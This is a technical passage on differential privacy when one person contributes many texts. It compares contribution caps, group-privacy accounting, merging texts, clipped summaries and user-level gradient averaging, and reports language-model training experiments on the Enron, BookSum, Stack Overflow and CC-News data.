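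Real collections of text often look more like this last case than like the one Charles and colleagues calculated. In the Enron emails, the median sender has two training records, so a cap of 100 would leave most senders' contributions unchanged, but the guarantee would have to cover people with 100 records. How much harm a higher cap does therefore depends on how many records it adds to the whole dataset, and the insurer has to check this before assuming that it does none.

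### A formula for large groups

Ganesh's method requires numerical software. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, derive an explicit formula instead. For one step of DP-SGD, their bound on the Rényi divergence at order α is

(1/(α − 1)) · ln Σⱼ Pr[J = j] · e^((α−1)·α·j²/(2σ²))

The bounds for separate steps add up, and a standard conversion then gives epsilon and delta. The formula replaces Mironov's general conversion, which works only for group sizes that are powers of two. Mironov's bound triples each time the group size doubles, so for 64 records it is 729 times the one-record value.

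Jiang and colleagues prove that their bound is smaller by a factor that grows roughly as k^0.58. The proof assumes that the noise multiplier rises in proportion to k and that a batch contains more than one of the person's records on average. With their more exact constant, the bound for 64 records is smaller by a factor of about 6. In numerical comparisons with 16 to 256 records, their formula often required less than a tenth of the noise that the older conversion did. It also came close to a lower limit that no analysis can beat. That limit rises in proportion to the group size, so better accounting cannot remove the need for more noise when protecting more records.

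Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers at an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. The two conversions led to similar accuracy for groups of up to 16 records, but the new formula gave clearly better models from 32 records upward. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the older conversion required so much noise for large groups that a neural network did little better than guessing.

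Small groups probably benefit less because, when noise is high, the formula's bound grows with the average of J², while the exact privacy loss grows with the square of the average of J. For ten records at a rate of 0.01, these are 0.109 and 0.01, so the formula leaves out most of the protection that random sampling provides. For 64 records at a rate of 0.03, they are much closer, at 5.5 and 3.7. In the earlier example with ten records, 2,000 steps and a noise multiplier of 2, the formula gives an epsilon of about 80, compared with 14 from the exact calculation and 19 from the general lemma. Ganesh's calculation is therefore the better choice for a customer with a few documents.

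Jiang and colleagues also cover randomised response, whose epsilon does not keep growing with k. As they define it, the program computes a yes-or-no answer from the data, then publishes that answer with probability p and the opposite otherwise. Suppose the insurer publishes whether more than 100 messages mention diabetes, and p is 0.73. Ana's messages can at most flip the true answer, so her epsilon is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, whether she wrote one message or a thousand. For a thousand messages, the linear rule would give about 1,000. However, the insurer learns very little, because the published answer is wrong 27 per cent of the time.

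### Several records per person in synthetic data

Programs that generate private synthetic data often combine several methods. A program may discover which categories occur in the data, choose which statistics to measure, add noise to them and then train a language model with DP-SGD. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (October 2026) describes the usual practice of keeping one randomly chosen record per person. This keeps the accounting simple but biases the results towards people who contribute little. The alternative is to keep up to k records per person and calculate the person's privacy loss separately for each part of the program.

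The privacy parameters become k times as large, as before, both for the exponential mechanism that chooses the statistics and for the Gaussian noise added to them. The analyst then combines the full privacy loss distributions of all the parts instead of adding up their epsilons and deltas.

Discovering categories needs more care. As with the words and codes in the earlier example, the program publishes a category if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 and a threshold of 10.5, a category that occurs in only one record has a one in a million chance of being published. If Ana has ten records in a category that nobody else uses, the chance is 40 per cent. If her ten records are instead in ten different categories that nobody else uses, the chance that at least one of those categories is published is only about one in 100,000.

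The calculation must cover the worst way of distributing Ana's records. There are roughly 100,000 ways to split 46 records, few enough for a computer to check them all. To restore the original chance in Ana's worst case, the program has to raise the threshold to about 19.5, which makes it miss more rare categories.

*Tight End-to-End Accounting* does not test whether keeping k records produces better synthetic data than keeping one, but the diabetes count shows how the comparison depends on scale. Keeping one message per customer gives an error of 9, and keeping all ten of Ana's gives an average error of 10, which is about the same. If the insurer had 100 times as many customers with the same habits, the error from discarding messages would grow to 900, while the noise would still add only about 10. For a total count, keeping several records therefore becomes more attractive as the dataset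 grows.

### Every model in the run, and truly random batches

Ganesh's calculation assumes that the observer sees the model after every step. A company usually releases only the final model, so the true privacy loss might be smaller. Known proofs of such an improvement need further assumptions, such as a convex loss function, which has no separate valleys for training to settle in. The loss functions of neural networks are generally not convex. Ganesh conjectures that the improvement is marginal or even zero for general non-convex problems.

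The amount of noise needed also depends on how the program forms its batches. The calculation uses Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently. The batch size therefore varies from step to step, which makes the program run slower on modern hardware. The program can instead draw a random batch of fixed size at each step, but each of Ana's records then takes the place of someone else's. Ganesh shows that this lets a record shift the sum by twice as much, so the insurer needs about twice the noise for nearly the same epsilon.

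Many companies and researchers instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into equal batches and work through them in order, as *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes of many large-scale implementations. They often report the epsilon for Poisson sampling, which may be lower than the true value. With shuffling, each record appears exactly once per pass, so an observer who can rule out 99 of 100 batches knows that the record is in the remaining one. Under Poisson sampling, the record might not have appeared at all.

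The steps are also no longer independent, so convolving their privacy losses does not give a valid total. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) describes a scheme that resembles shuffling but is easier to analyse. The scheme independently assigns each record to one random position and uses the record at that position in every pass. Analysts can estimate delta by simulating the run's privacy loss many times, which does not require independent steps.

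Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured how much the mismatch matters. They trained many models with and without a chosen record, tried to tell the two cases apart, and converted their success rate into a lower bound on the true epsilon. The bound was up to four times the epsilon reported under the Poisson assumption. For an image classifier with a stated epsilon of 1, the bound was 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 it was 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. For a variant that cuts the data into batches and then shuffles only their order, the bound was 1.00 where the stated epsilon was 0.1.

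Annamalai and colleagues caution that the gaps often appear only with small batches and fairly powerful attackers. They inserted a single record in each run, so their measurements don't show whether the gap widens for a person who contributes ten. Charles and colleagues shuffled the data in their training experiments but used Poisson accounting. They consider this reasonable for comparing algorithms but advise against reporting the resulting figures as guarantees for sensitive data.

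## Treating a person as one unit: merging texts, summaries or gradients

An insurer that merges each person's data limits the combined contribution of all Ana's messages, so she and Ben get the same epsilon however much she wrote. The insurer can apply this limit to the texts themselves, to a numerical summary of them, or to the gradients used to train a model, and the choice affects what it can publish.

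### One private text per person

Suppose the insurer wants to give an outside analyst a privatised version of its messages. *SynTF* (Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2018) turns each text into a list of word counts. It draws n words at random from the text, in proportion to how often each appears, and replaces each one with a word from a fixed vocabulary, favouring words with a similar meaning. The analyst learns only how often each substitute occurs, which is enough to sort texts by topic but doesn't preserve word order.

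The swap uses the exponential mechanism. The probability of replacing word v with word w is proportional to e^(ε·s(v,w)/2), where s(v, w) is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the original word changes the probability of any substitute by a factor of at most e^ε. This limit still holds when the original word is drawn at random from the text. The n draws are independent, so the whole output has an epsilon of at most nε.

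Weggenmann and Kerschbaum treat any two texts as neighbours, even a statement about food and a conversation about politics. The bound therefore depends on the length of the output but not on the length or content of the original. The insurer could join Ana's ten messages, privatise the result as one text and get a guarantee that covers all ten.

But joining the messages does not by itself lower her epsilon. If the program privatises ten 100-word messages at ε per word and releases them at full length, composition gives a total of 1,000ε, whether it joins them first or privatises them separately. Releasing only 100 words from the joined text reduces the total to 100ε, but so does releasing ten words from each separate message. In general, the total for k documents of n words is knε either way, and only a shorter output lowers it.

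A shorter output tends to keep words Ana repeated and lose those she used once. If "diabetes" appears once in each message, a 100-word output has a 63 per cent chance of including it. For "wrist", which appears in only one message, the chance is about 10 per cent. These figures are almost the same whether the program draws 100 words from the joined text or ten from each message.

Merging Ana's messages into one text hides how many she wrote if the insurer releases one output per customer and makes all outputs equally long. Without merging, ten outputs linked to her account reveal that she wrote ten messages, because the composition bound only compares them with ten other texts. If the insurer keeps 1,000 words for Ana, it must also release 1,000 for Ben, and his epsilon rises tenfold although he wrote only 100 words.

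The epsilons in the SynTF experiments were very large. Weggenmann and Kerschbaum tested outputs of 100 to 200 words, and their preferred setting had a privacy loss of about 25.4 per word. At that rate, a 100-word output has an epsilon of 2,540 and ten such outputs together have an epsilon of 25,400, both too large to guarantee anything useful. Much of this privacy loss comes from the size of the vocabulary. They calculate that if only ten of 30,000 words are acceptable substitutes, the per-word setting must be at least 16 for the program to pick an acceptable one half the time.

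The method still made authors harder to identify. Weggenmann and Kerschbaum tested it on newsgroup postings by ten suspected authors and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. The attacker's score fell from 0.64 to 0.42, while the score for sorting postings by topic fell only from 0.69 to 0.60. But the attacker attributed postings one at a time, so the test does not measure how much ten outputs by the same author reveal together.

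Some newer programs rewrite a whole document in a single private step. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes, 2025) uses one called DP-BART, whose guarantee covers any two documents. Its epsilon applies once per run, so joining Ana's ten messages into one document reduces her bound from ten times epsilon to epsilon. The bound again falls because less is released, since one rewritten text has to cover the content of all ten messages.

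Joining texts also removes structure that analysts often need. A joined text has no single date, so the insurer could no longer count mentions of diabetes by month. It may also have no single label. In the newsgroup data, the label is the group where a posting appeared, and some authors posted in several groups. Merging their postings would have left the topic classifier without a single correct label to learn for each of those authors.

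Length limits can remove still more text. Charles and colleagues trained their language model on sequences of 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the insurer cut Ana's joined text to that length, roughly one of her ten messages would remain, and which one would depend on the order in which they were joined.

### Dividing a fixed budget among the words

An insurer that wants to release all of Ana's words can first fix her total epsilon, then divide it among the words. A total of 100 spread evenly over 1,000 words leaves 0.1 per word, far less than the 25.4 in the SynTF experiments.

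Meisenbacher and colleagues divide the total epsilon unevenly among a document's words, reasoning that some words reveal more than others. Their program scores each word by its information content, part of speech and whether it belongs to a name, place or organisation. Two more scores estimate how much the word adds to the meaning of the text. The program averages the five scores and gives words with higher averages a smaller share of epsilon, and so more noise.

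Meisenbacher and colleagues found that, for the same total epsilon, dividing it unevenly generally protected the text better against attacks than dividing it evenly, but nearly always made the text less useful and less coherent. The stated guarantee for the document is the same either way, because the shares add up to the same total.

They treat the document as the final unit, although they note that the same addition extends to all of a user's documents. For Ana, the insurer would have to set one total for all ten messages. If it gives each message its own total of 100, her bound is 1,000, however the program divides the 100 within each message.

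Many of these methods start from a guarantee for a single word, a model that *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes as "one user, one word". Simply adding up the shares also assumes that both texts in the comparison receive the same epsilon at each position. *STAMP* (2026), which sets epsilon by groups of words, states its theorem only for texts whose words fall into the same groups in the same order. If "diabetes" belongs to a sensitive group and "parking" does not, the theorem does not cover a comparison between a message about diabetes and one about parking.

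### Clipping a summary of each person's messages

If the insurer needs only an overview of what customers write about, it can merge numbers instead of texts. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, presents a system called DP-SPIN that works this way. The insurer fixes a list of topics in advance, using public or separate data. For each message, the program gives a few topics a weight, with a total of at most 1. It then adds up the weights of all of a person's messages to get a vector z, and scales the vector down if its total exceeds a public bound B:

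Clip(z) = B · z / max(B, ‖z‖₁)

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the weights. Suppose nine of Ana's messages have a weight of 1 on diabetes, and the tenth is half about diabetes and half about her wrist. Her sum is 9.5 for diabetes and 0.5 for injuries. With B = 1, clipping scales these to 0.95 and 0.05. Ben's single message contributes 1 to diabetes and needs no clipping.

Removing either customer now changes the topic totals by at most 1 combined, and so would removing someone with 5,000 messages. Laplace noise of scale 1 on each total therefore gives everyone an epsilon of 1. With replace-one neighbours, one person's weights can disappear from some topics while another's appear in others, so the combined change can reach 2 and the noise scale has to double to keep epsilon at 1.

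In this example, keeping one of Ana's messages at random would give the same result on average. The program would keep a message entirely about diabetes nine times out of ten and the mixed one otherwise, for an average of 0.95 and 0.05. Clipping the sum removes this randomness, which matters most for topics that few people mention. It preserves the volume of Ana's messages no better than a cap of one message does.

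A higher bound keeps more of that volume but adds noise for everyone. With B = 10, Ana's 9.5 and 0.5 would count in full, but the noise on every topic would be ten times larger.

DP-SPIN publishes only the leading topics, ten in the main experiments, with their noisy totals. A language model turns this list into a short report without access to any message, and a checking program rejects statements that the list does not support. The report has the same privacy guarantee as the list because it is produced by post-processing the list. It cannot mention a topic missing from the original list, quote a customer or say when a problem began.

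Razeghi tested the system on Amazon and Yelp reviews, treating each reviewer as one unit, with B = 1. When the program added noise to every topic's total and then picked the ten largest, it kept nearly all the weight of the true top ten at every epsilon tested. Choosing the topics first with the exponential mechanism worked less well at small epsilons. However, Razeghi defines the "true" totals as sums of already clipped vectors, so the scores measure the damage from noise but not any distortion from clipping prolific reviewers.

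Merging also requires the insurer to know which records belong to the same person. Razeghi's third dataset, complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has no stable identifier for complainants, so Razeghi could test it only at record level.

The bound must also cover every step that uses the data. URANIA, an earlier system for summarising chatbot conversations, sorts the conversations into clusters and then counts keywords in each cluster. Razeghi points out that one user's conversations can affect the clustering and several of the later counts. Clipping the user's contribution in only one of those counts would leave the other effects unbounded.

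### Averaging a person's gradients

When the insurer trains a model, it can merge each customer's gradients and still use the full text of each message. In user-level sampling, the program picks each customer for a batch with probability q. It then takes up to G messages from each chosen customer, computes a gradient for each message and averages that customer's gradients. It clips this average, rather than each gradient, to length C. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary DP-SGD.

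A customer can shift the sum by at most C and has probability q of being in a batch, no matter how many messages they wrote. The privacy calculation is therefore the same as for a single record. In the earlier run of 2,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.01, Ana's epsilon falls from about 14 to about 1.0, the same as Ben's.

User-level sampling can also use more of a prolific person's records. Under record-level sampling with a cap of ten, the insurer keeps ten messages per customer and never trains on the rest. With user-level sampling and G = 10, the program can draw ten different messages each time it picks a customer. It picks each customer about 20 times over 2,000 steps, so it could use up to about 200 messages from someone who wrote thousands, without raising that person's epsilon.

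Averaging changes what the model learns, though. Ana's ten messages together count about as much as Ben's one, so the model fits the typical customer more closely than the typical message. If a few customers write most of the messages about a rare problem, that problem will have less weight in training than it has in the data.

The method also takes more engineering work. The program has to keep customer identifiers with the training data, build batches by customer and clip one average per customer. Ponomareva and colleagues report that none of the well-known libraries for private training has user-level sampling built in, whereas a contribution cap requires no change to the training program.

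### When averaging reduces the noise

Giving Ana and Ben the same epsilon does not necessarily make the model more accurate. Charles and colleagues compare how much noise user-level and record-level sampling add at the same user-level epsilon and the same amount of computation, measured in gradients per step. If user-level sampling averages G records from each of M people, record-level sampling gets an average batch of G·M records.

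Let L_R be the length of the longest gradient from a single record, and L_U the length of the longest average over one person's G records. Charles and colleagues set the clipping threshold to these lengths, so that clipping alters nothing. After the program divides by the batch size, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ_R · L_R / (G · M) for record-level sampling

σ_U · L_U / M for user-level sampling

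where σ_R and σ_U are the noise multipliers that each method needs for the chosen epsilon. User-level sampling adds less noise when G · σ_U · L_U is smaller than σ_R · L_R.

The result depends on how a person's gradients point. If Ana's ten gradients all have length L and the same direction, their average also has length L. If they are all perpendicular to one another, their sum has length √10 · L and their average about 0.32 · L. The program can then clip at 0.32 · L without losing anything, and the noise shrinks with the threshold. In general, if the cosine of the angle between any two of k gradients is c, the average has length

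L · √((1 + (k − 1) · c) / k)

The following table compares user-level and record-level sampling for 10,000 customers with ten messages each. Both methods run for 2,000 steps at a sampling rate of 0.01, which gives batches of about 1,000 messages. For an epsilon of about 1.0 at a delta of 10⁻⁶, user-level sampling needs a noise multiplier of 2 and record-level sampling needs about 18. Lengths and noise are in units of L.

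| Ten gradients from one person | Length of their average | Noise, user-level sampling | Noise, record-level sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction (c = 1) | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Partly aligned (c = 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Perpendicular (c = 0) | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

Merging adds slightly more noise when a person's gradients all point in the same direction, but reduces the noise by about two thirds when they are perpendicular. The two methods add equal noise when the cosine between gradients is about 0.8, so in this example moderate variety within each person's messages is enough to favour merging. Gradients that partly oppose one another would shrink the average further, but the model would also have less to learn from that person.

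Charles and colleagues made similar calculations for 1,024 people with 32 records each. When each person's gradients all pointed in the same direction, record-level sampling had less noise than user-level sampling in nearly all settings. When each person's gradients were perpendicular, user-level sampling often had less noise, especially when epsilon was small or the computing budget was large.

Epsilon matters because the occasional large contributions under user-level sampling stand out more when noise is low, so the method needs relatively more noise to hide them. More computation helps user-level sampling because the program can average more records per person and lower the clipping threshold. Record-level sampling can use the extra computation only for larger batches.

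The program can also use extra computation to include more people in each batch. Charles and colleagues propose a simple rule for choosing between more people and more records per person. Starting from a small batch, the program estimates how much doubling the records per person would shorten the average gradients. It then calculates how much doubling the number of people would reduce the noise multiplier relative to the batch size. It makes whichever change helps more and repeats the process until it reaches the limit on computation.

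A single clipping threshold for everyone is hard to set when some people repeat themselves and others do not. If most customers write about varied subjects, a low threshold suits them, but Ana's messages are similar, so their average may be long enough that the program cuts it down. The threshold protects her either way, but the model learns less from her when her average is cut. Charles and colleagues found that the median length across a sample of users worked well as an estimate of L_U, although their formula uses the maximum. They also note that choosing a threshold by looking at the data is common but not itself private.

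They tested the effect of variety on artificial data from 256 people, each with 16 points scattered around a personal average. The task was to estimate the population average. Averaging several points per person helped most when each person's points varied widely, when epsilon was small or when the computing budget was large. Using one point per sampled person was about as accurate as record-level sampling, or better, in every setting.

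### What theory says about many records per person

The square root also appears in theoretical work on user-level privacy. Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* that, for several learning tasks, the error due to privacy can shrink in proportion to 1/√k when each person contributes k records. They note that with standard methods this error does not shrink as k grows.

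Their main results assume that everyone's records are independent draws from the same distribution. The distance between averages of k such records shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The program first uses a private estimate to find a narrow interval that contains the averages. It moves any average outside the interval to the nearest edge, then adds noise in proportion to the interval's width instead of the full range of possible values.

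The improvement may require many records per person. Suppose the insurer scores the satisfaction expressed in each message from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A simple method averages each customer's scores, averages those means over n customers and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/(nε). The method of Levy and colleagues adds noise of scale 8τ/(nε), where τ is the distance within which the customers' averages lie.

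With 10,000 customers, the most extreme averages lie about four standard deviations from the centre, so τ is roughly 2/√k. The noise is smaller than in the simple method only if customers have more than about 64 messages each. With ten messages each, the noise is about 2.5 times that of the simple method, and with 1,000 it is a quarter. For high-dimensional data, the bound on the variance of the noise contains a constant of 102,400. These results therefore show how the error shrinks as k grows, but not that merging ten records helps in practice.

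Adding people reduces the privacy error faster than adding records per person. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people, so the insurer can halve it by doubling its customers or by collecting four times as many messages from each existing customer. Levy and colleagues also prove that with a fixed number of people, some error remains however many records each person contributes.

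Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, apply the same idea to training models with convex loss functions. At each step, their program averages each person's gradients and counts how many other people's averages are nearby. It keeps a person whose average is close to those of at least two thirds of the others, drops a person with fewer than half nearby, and chooses at random for anyone in between. It then adds noise in proportion to the small distance between the remaining averages. If the averages are too scattered, the program stops.

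This was the first method to reach the best possible error rate for such problems with a running time that grows at a practical rate, and it doesn't require a smooth loss function. *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) and *Linear-Time User-Level DP-SCO via Robust Statistics* (2025) aim for greater speed. Charles and colleagues consider methods of this type hard to scale to large language models, so user-level sampling uses plain averaging and clipping instead of searching for outliers.

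*User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to convert any record-level method into a user-level one. If each person contributes k records, the number of people needed to meet the privacy requirement falls by a factor of roughly √k. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a task that needs 10,000 people with one record each for privacy would need about 3,200 with ten records each.

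The proof shows that changing one person's k records usually causes a privacy loss of only about √k times epsilon. This is consistent with the linear rule, which covers the worst case. If the old and new records are independent draws from the same distribution, some of the k changes raise the loss and others lower it, so they partly cancel. But Ana's ten messages about diabetes can all raise the loss, which can then reach ten times epsilon.

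Differential privacy has to cover such cases too. The algorithm by Ghazi and colleagues therefore first runs a noisy test of whether the data is close to a dataset for which the smaller loss does not hold. If it is, the algorithm publishes nothing. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient, and Charles and colleagues describe the search it requires as intractable.

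In all three methods, the assumption of independent draws affects only accuracy. The privacy guarantee holds for any data, including ten copies of the same message. But the assumption fits text poorly, because real customers return to the same subjects and phrases, so knowing that Ana wrote a message tells an observer something about its content. Levy and colleagues extend their results to people whose distributions differ slightly, and note that extra records bring no improvement when the distributions are arbitrary. Real collections lie between these cases, so for ten documents the gain from averaging could range from nothing to a factor of about three.

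### Packing documents is not merging by person

Programs that train language models often combine documents for a different reason: the model processes sequences of a fixed length, and padding short documents to that length wastes computation. Filling each sequence with several documents instead is called packing. A common version joins all documents end to end and cuts the result into equal pieces. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes cutting joined documents into sequences of 16,000 tokens, with long documents split into pieces that a shuffle then scatters.

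Packing usually ignores who wrote each message. If the insurer shuffles its messages and packs them into sequences of 1,024 tokens, each sequence holds about eight messages, mostly from different customers. Ana's ten messages end up in about ten sequences. DP-SGD with one sequence as its privacy unit would hide any one of these sequences, but Ana's person-level epsilon would still have to account for all of them.

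Packing documents into sequences can unintentionally change the unit that a privacy guarantee covers. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with an epsilon of at most 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several documents, and a long document may span several sequences. The report states that the guarantee applies to sequences after packing, and that two copies of the same sequence count as separate units. Reading the epsilon of 2 as a per-document guarantee would therefore overstate the protection of long or repeated documents.

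Even if Ana's message is short enough to fit inside one sequence, removing it does not remove the sequence, because other customers' messages are still in it. The program clips the sequence's gradient to length C with or without her message, but the two clipped gradients can point in opposite directions, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. If the program joins all messages before cutting them into sequences, removing one also shifts every later cut, so thousands of sequences may change.

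Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off when using standard software for private fine-tuning, or adjusting the sensitivity and the privacy accounting. They add that some packing methods group similar documents, so the content of one sequence depends on other people's data.

An insurer could use packing to merge each customer's messages by filling each sequence with messages from only one customer and keeping at most one sequence per customer. Ana's ten messages of 100 words come to roughly 1,300 tokens, so a 1,024-token sequence would hold seven or eight of them. The insurer would leave out the rest, so protecting the sequence would protect everything she contributed to the training data.

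## Training experiments that compare the two approaches

The calculations so far show how much noise each method adds, but a model can also lose accuracy because some text is left out of its training. Two 2024 studies, one by Chua and colleagues and one by Charles and colleagues, measured the combined effect by training language models with record-level and user-level sampling at the same user-level epsilon. User-level sampling did better in most of their tests. On the Enron emails, its advantage was less than 1 per cent, smaller than the effect of changing the contribution cap or retuning the training settings.

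### The models and the data

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a public model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Their main dataset was the Enron emails, with 240,173 training records from roughly 18,000 senders. They treated each sender as the person to protect.

The preprocessing removed forwarded messages and made a separate record for every recipient, so an email to 30 colleagues became 30 records with the same text. Some of the 5,049 records from the busiest sender may therefore be copies of mass mailings.

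The second dataset, BookSum, contains passages from books, and the unit is the book. Its 9,600 training records come from about 184 books, with a median of 28.5 records per book and a maximum of 266.

They scored each model by its perplexity on records held back from training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability of pᵢ, its perplexity over n tokens is

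e^(−(1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Scores are comparable only when the test text and the way it is split into tokens are the same.

Charles and colleagues reported the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so a fall of 0.01 in loss is a fall of about 1 per cent in perplexity. They trained their own model, with 350 million weights, on general web text after removing near-copies of the fine-tuning data and every page from the same websites. This reduced the web text from 364.6 million documents to 325.9 million. A model already trained on the private text gains less from private fine-tuning, so an overlap would have made the fine-tuning look less useful than it is.

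They fine-tuned the model on two much larger collections. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, supplied about 136 million examples from 342,477 users. The median user has 183 examples and the most active has about 194,000. CC-News has 708,241 news articles from 8,759 web domains, and they treated each domain as one user. After they dropped domains with a single article and set some articles aside for testing, 7,417 domains remained for training, with a median of 16 articles.

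Charles and colleagues also gave both methods the same amount of computation, measured in gradients per step. Chua and colleagues instead tuned the batch size, number of steps, learning rate and clipping threshold separately for each method and reported the best result. In their comparison, the two methods may therefore have used different amounts of computation.

### Setting the contribution cap

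Under record-level sampling, a higher cap allows training on more text but can require more noise. The table gives perplexities that Chua and colleagues measured with randomly chosen records. The last column is for training without noise.

| Dataset and cap | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 2 | 35.68 | 32.04 | 30.13 | 23.01 |
| Enron, 5 | 34.06 | 30.99 | 28.77 | 19.96 |
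| Enron, 10 | 35.28 | 31.50 | 28.51 | 19.53 |
| BookSum, 2 | 27.31 | 27.14 | 27.08 | 26.07 |
| BookSum, 10 | 27.45 | 27.17 | 27.02 | 25.62 |
| BookSum, 50 | 27.49 | 29.68 | 27.22 | 25.43 |

More records per person always helped when training without noise. With noise, the best cap on records per person rose with epsilon, from 5 to 10 on Enron and from 2 to 10 on BookSum. The 29.68 result is probably a failed run or a misprint, because the same cap did much better at the stricter epsilon of 1.

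Which records were kept mattered less than how many. On Enron, with a cap of ten emails per sender, keeping the longest emails gave the lowest perplexity at every epsilon, but only 0.1 to 0.3 lower than keeping a random selection. On BookSum, the five selection rules that Chua and colleagues tried gave perplexities within 0.1 of each other.

Charles and colleagues looked for a rule for setting the cap before training, since trying many caps on a large model takes a lot of computation. They tested caps from a handful of records to many thousands, at epsilons from 1 to 64 and with several computing budgets. A cap near the median number of records per user worked well in all these settings. The best values were about 128 on Stack Overflow, where the median is 183, and 16 on CC-News, where the median is also 16. An organisation can estimate the median privately, which raises epsilon slightly.

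The rule makes sense because raising the cap beyond the median adds text from fewer than half of the users, while the guarantee has to cover users who reach the new cap. But the rule also discards most of the data in both datasets. A cap of 16 on CC-News keeps at most 18 per cent of the training articles, and a cap of 128 on Stack Overflow keeps at most 32 per cent of the examples.

The median rule would have done badly in the experiments of Chua and colleagues. The median Enron sender has two records, so the rule would have given a cap of two, which had the worst result of the three caps at every epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, it was 1.6 points worse than a cap of five. On BookSum, the rule would have given a cap of nearly 30, but a cap of two was best at epsilons of 1 and 3.

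The Enron result may partly reflect how the data was prepared. If a sender had fewer records than the cap, those records were repeated until they reached it, so a sender with two emails had about five copies of each at a cap of ten. This padding makes the dataset grow with the cap, so a higher cap needs little extra noise if the batch size stays the same.

For an insurer whose median customer wrote one message, the median rule would keep one message from each customer and discard nine of Ana's ten. The Enron figures suggest that the insurer should consider a somewhat higher cap. However, each trial on the real messages adds to the privacy loss, so the insurer would do better to compare caps on public data with a similar spread of contributions.

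### What to take from each person

User-level sampling can take different text each time it picks a person, which let Chua and colleagues combine it with merged texts. They joined all of a sender's records into one document and, each time the sender was sampled, took a random stretch of it equal to the model's maximum record length. A stretch of Ana's text could begin in the middle of one message and end in another.

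These random chunks gave the lowest perplexity on both datasets at all three epsilons. On Enron at an epsilon of 1, perplexity was 34.01 with random chunks, 34.22 with randomly chosen whole records, and 35.68 with the shortest records. This is probably because the model trains on more varied text over the run and because a chunk can fill the available length even if the person's messages are short. The privacy protection still came from clipping each person's averaged gradient, not from joining the texts.

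Averaging over more records per person helped on BookSum, but with diminishing returns. At an epsilon of 1, perplexity fell from 27.62 with two records to 27.38 with ten and 27.33 with fifty. On Enron, five records per sender did worse than two at every epsilon, although ten did best at epsilons of 1 and 8. The Enron results do not fit Chua and colleagues' description of the improvement as steady.

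When the number of gradients per step is fixed, taking more records from each person means including fewer people in the batch. Charles and colleagues tested this trade-off on Stack Overflow at an epsilon of 4. The best approach was to increase the batch to about 512 people with one record each before taking a second record from anyone. For every number of gradients per step they tested, the best number of records per person was at most a tenth of the number of people.

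Earlier experiments on the same data used 256 records from each of 1,000 people. They imitated training across users' phones, where communication is the bottleneck and it makes sense for each phone to do a lot of work. In a data centre, 64 records from each of 4,096 people gave a lower loss for about the same computation. These numbers can be chosen by repeatedly doubling either the number of people or the number of records per person, whichever reduces the noise more. At most budgets, this rule did about as well as a search that used the resulting loss to make each choice.

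If the insurer's data resembled the Stack Overflow data and it could compute at most 1,000 gradients per step, it would do better with one or two messages from each of 500 or more customers than with ten messages from each of 100.

### How large the difference is

Chua and colleagues then compared the two methods, using the longest records for record-level sampling and random chunks for user-level sampling. The perplexities were:

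| Epsilon | Enron, record-level | Enron, user-level | BookSum, record-level | BookSum, user-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.31 | 35.08 | 27.58 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.59 | 33.36 | 27.42 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.05 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User-level sampling did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but only very slightly. On Enron at an epsilon of 1, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 3.00 per cent with user-level sampling, compared with 2.98 per cent with the other approach.

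Other choices changed the results much more than the choice between the two methods. User-level sampling with random chunks and ten records per sender scored 29.87 on Enron at an epsilon of 8 before the final tuning and 28.32 after it, an improvement eight times the gap between the methods. Before the tuning, record-level sampling at the same cap was ahead by more than a point.

Some of the untuned results are also better than the final ones. Record-level sampling with the longest emails had reached 28.29 on Enron at an epsilon of 8, slightly better than the 28.32 for user-level sampling. On BookSum at an epsilon of 1, a cap of two had given 27.31, which would narrow the gap from 0.13 to 0.02. One BookSum setting, with ten random records per book at an epsilon of 1, appears twice in the study with different values, 27.34 and 27.45. The study includes no estimate of how much results vary between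 runs, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be chance.

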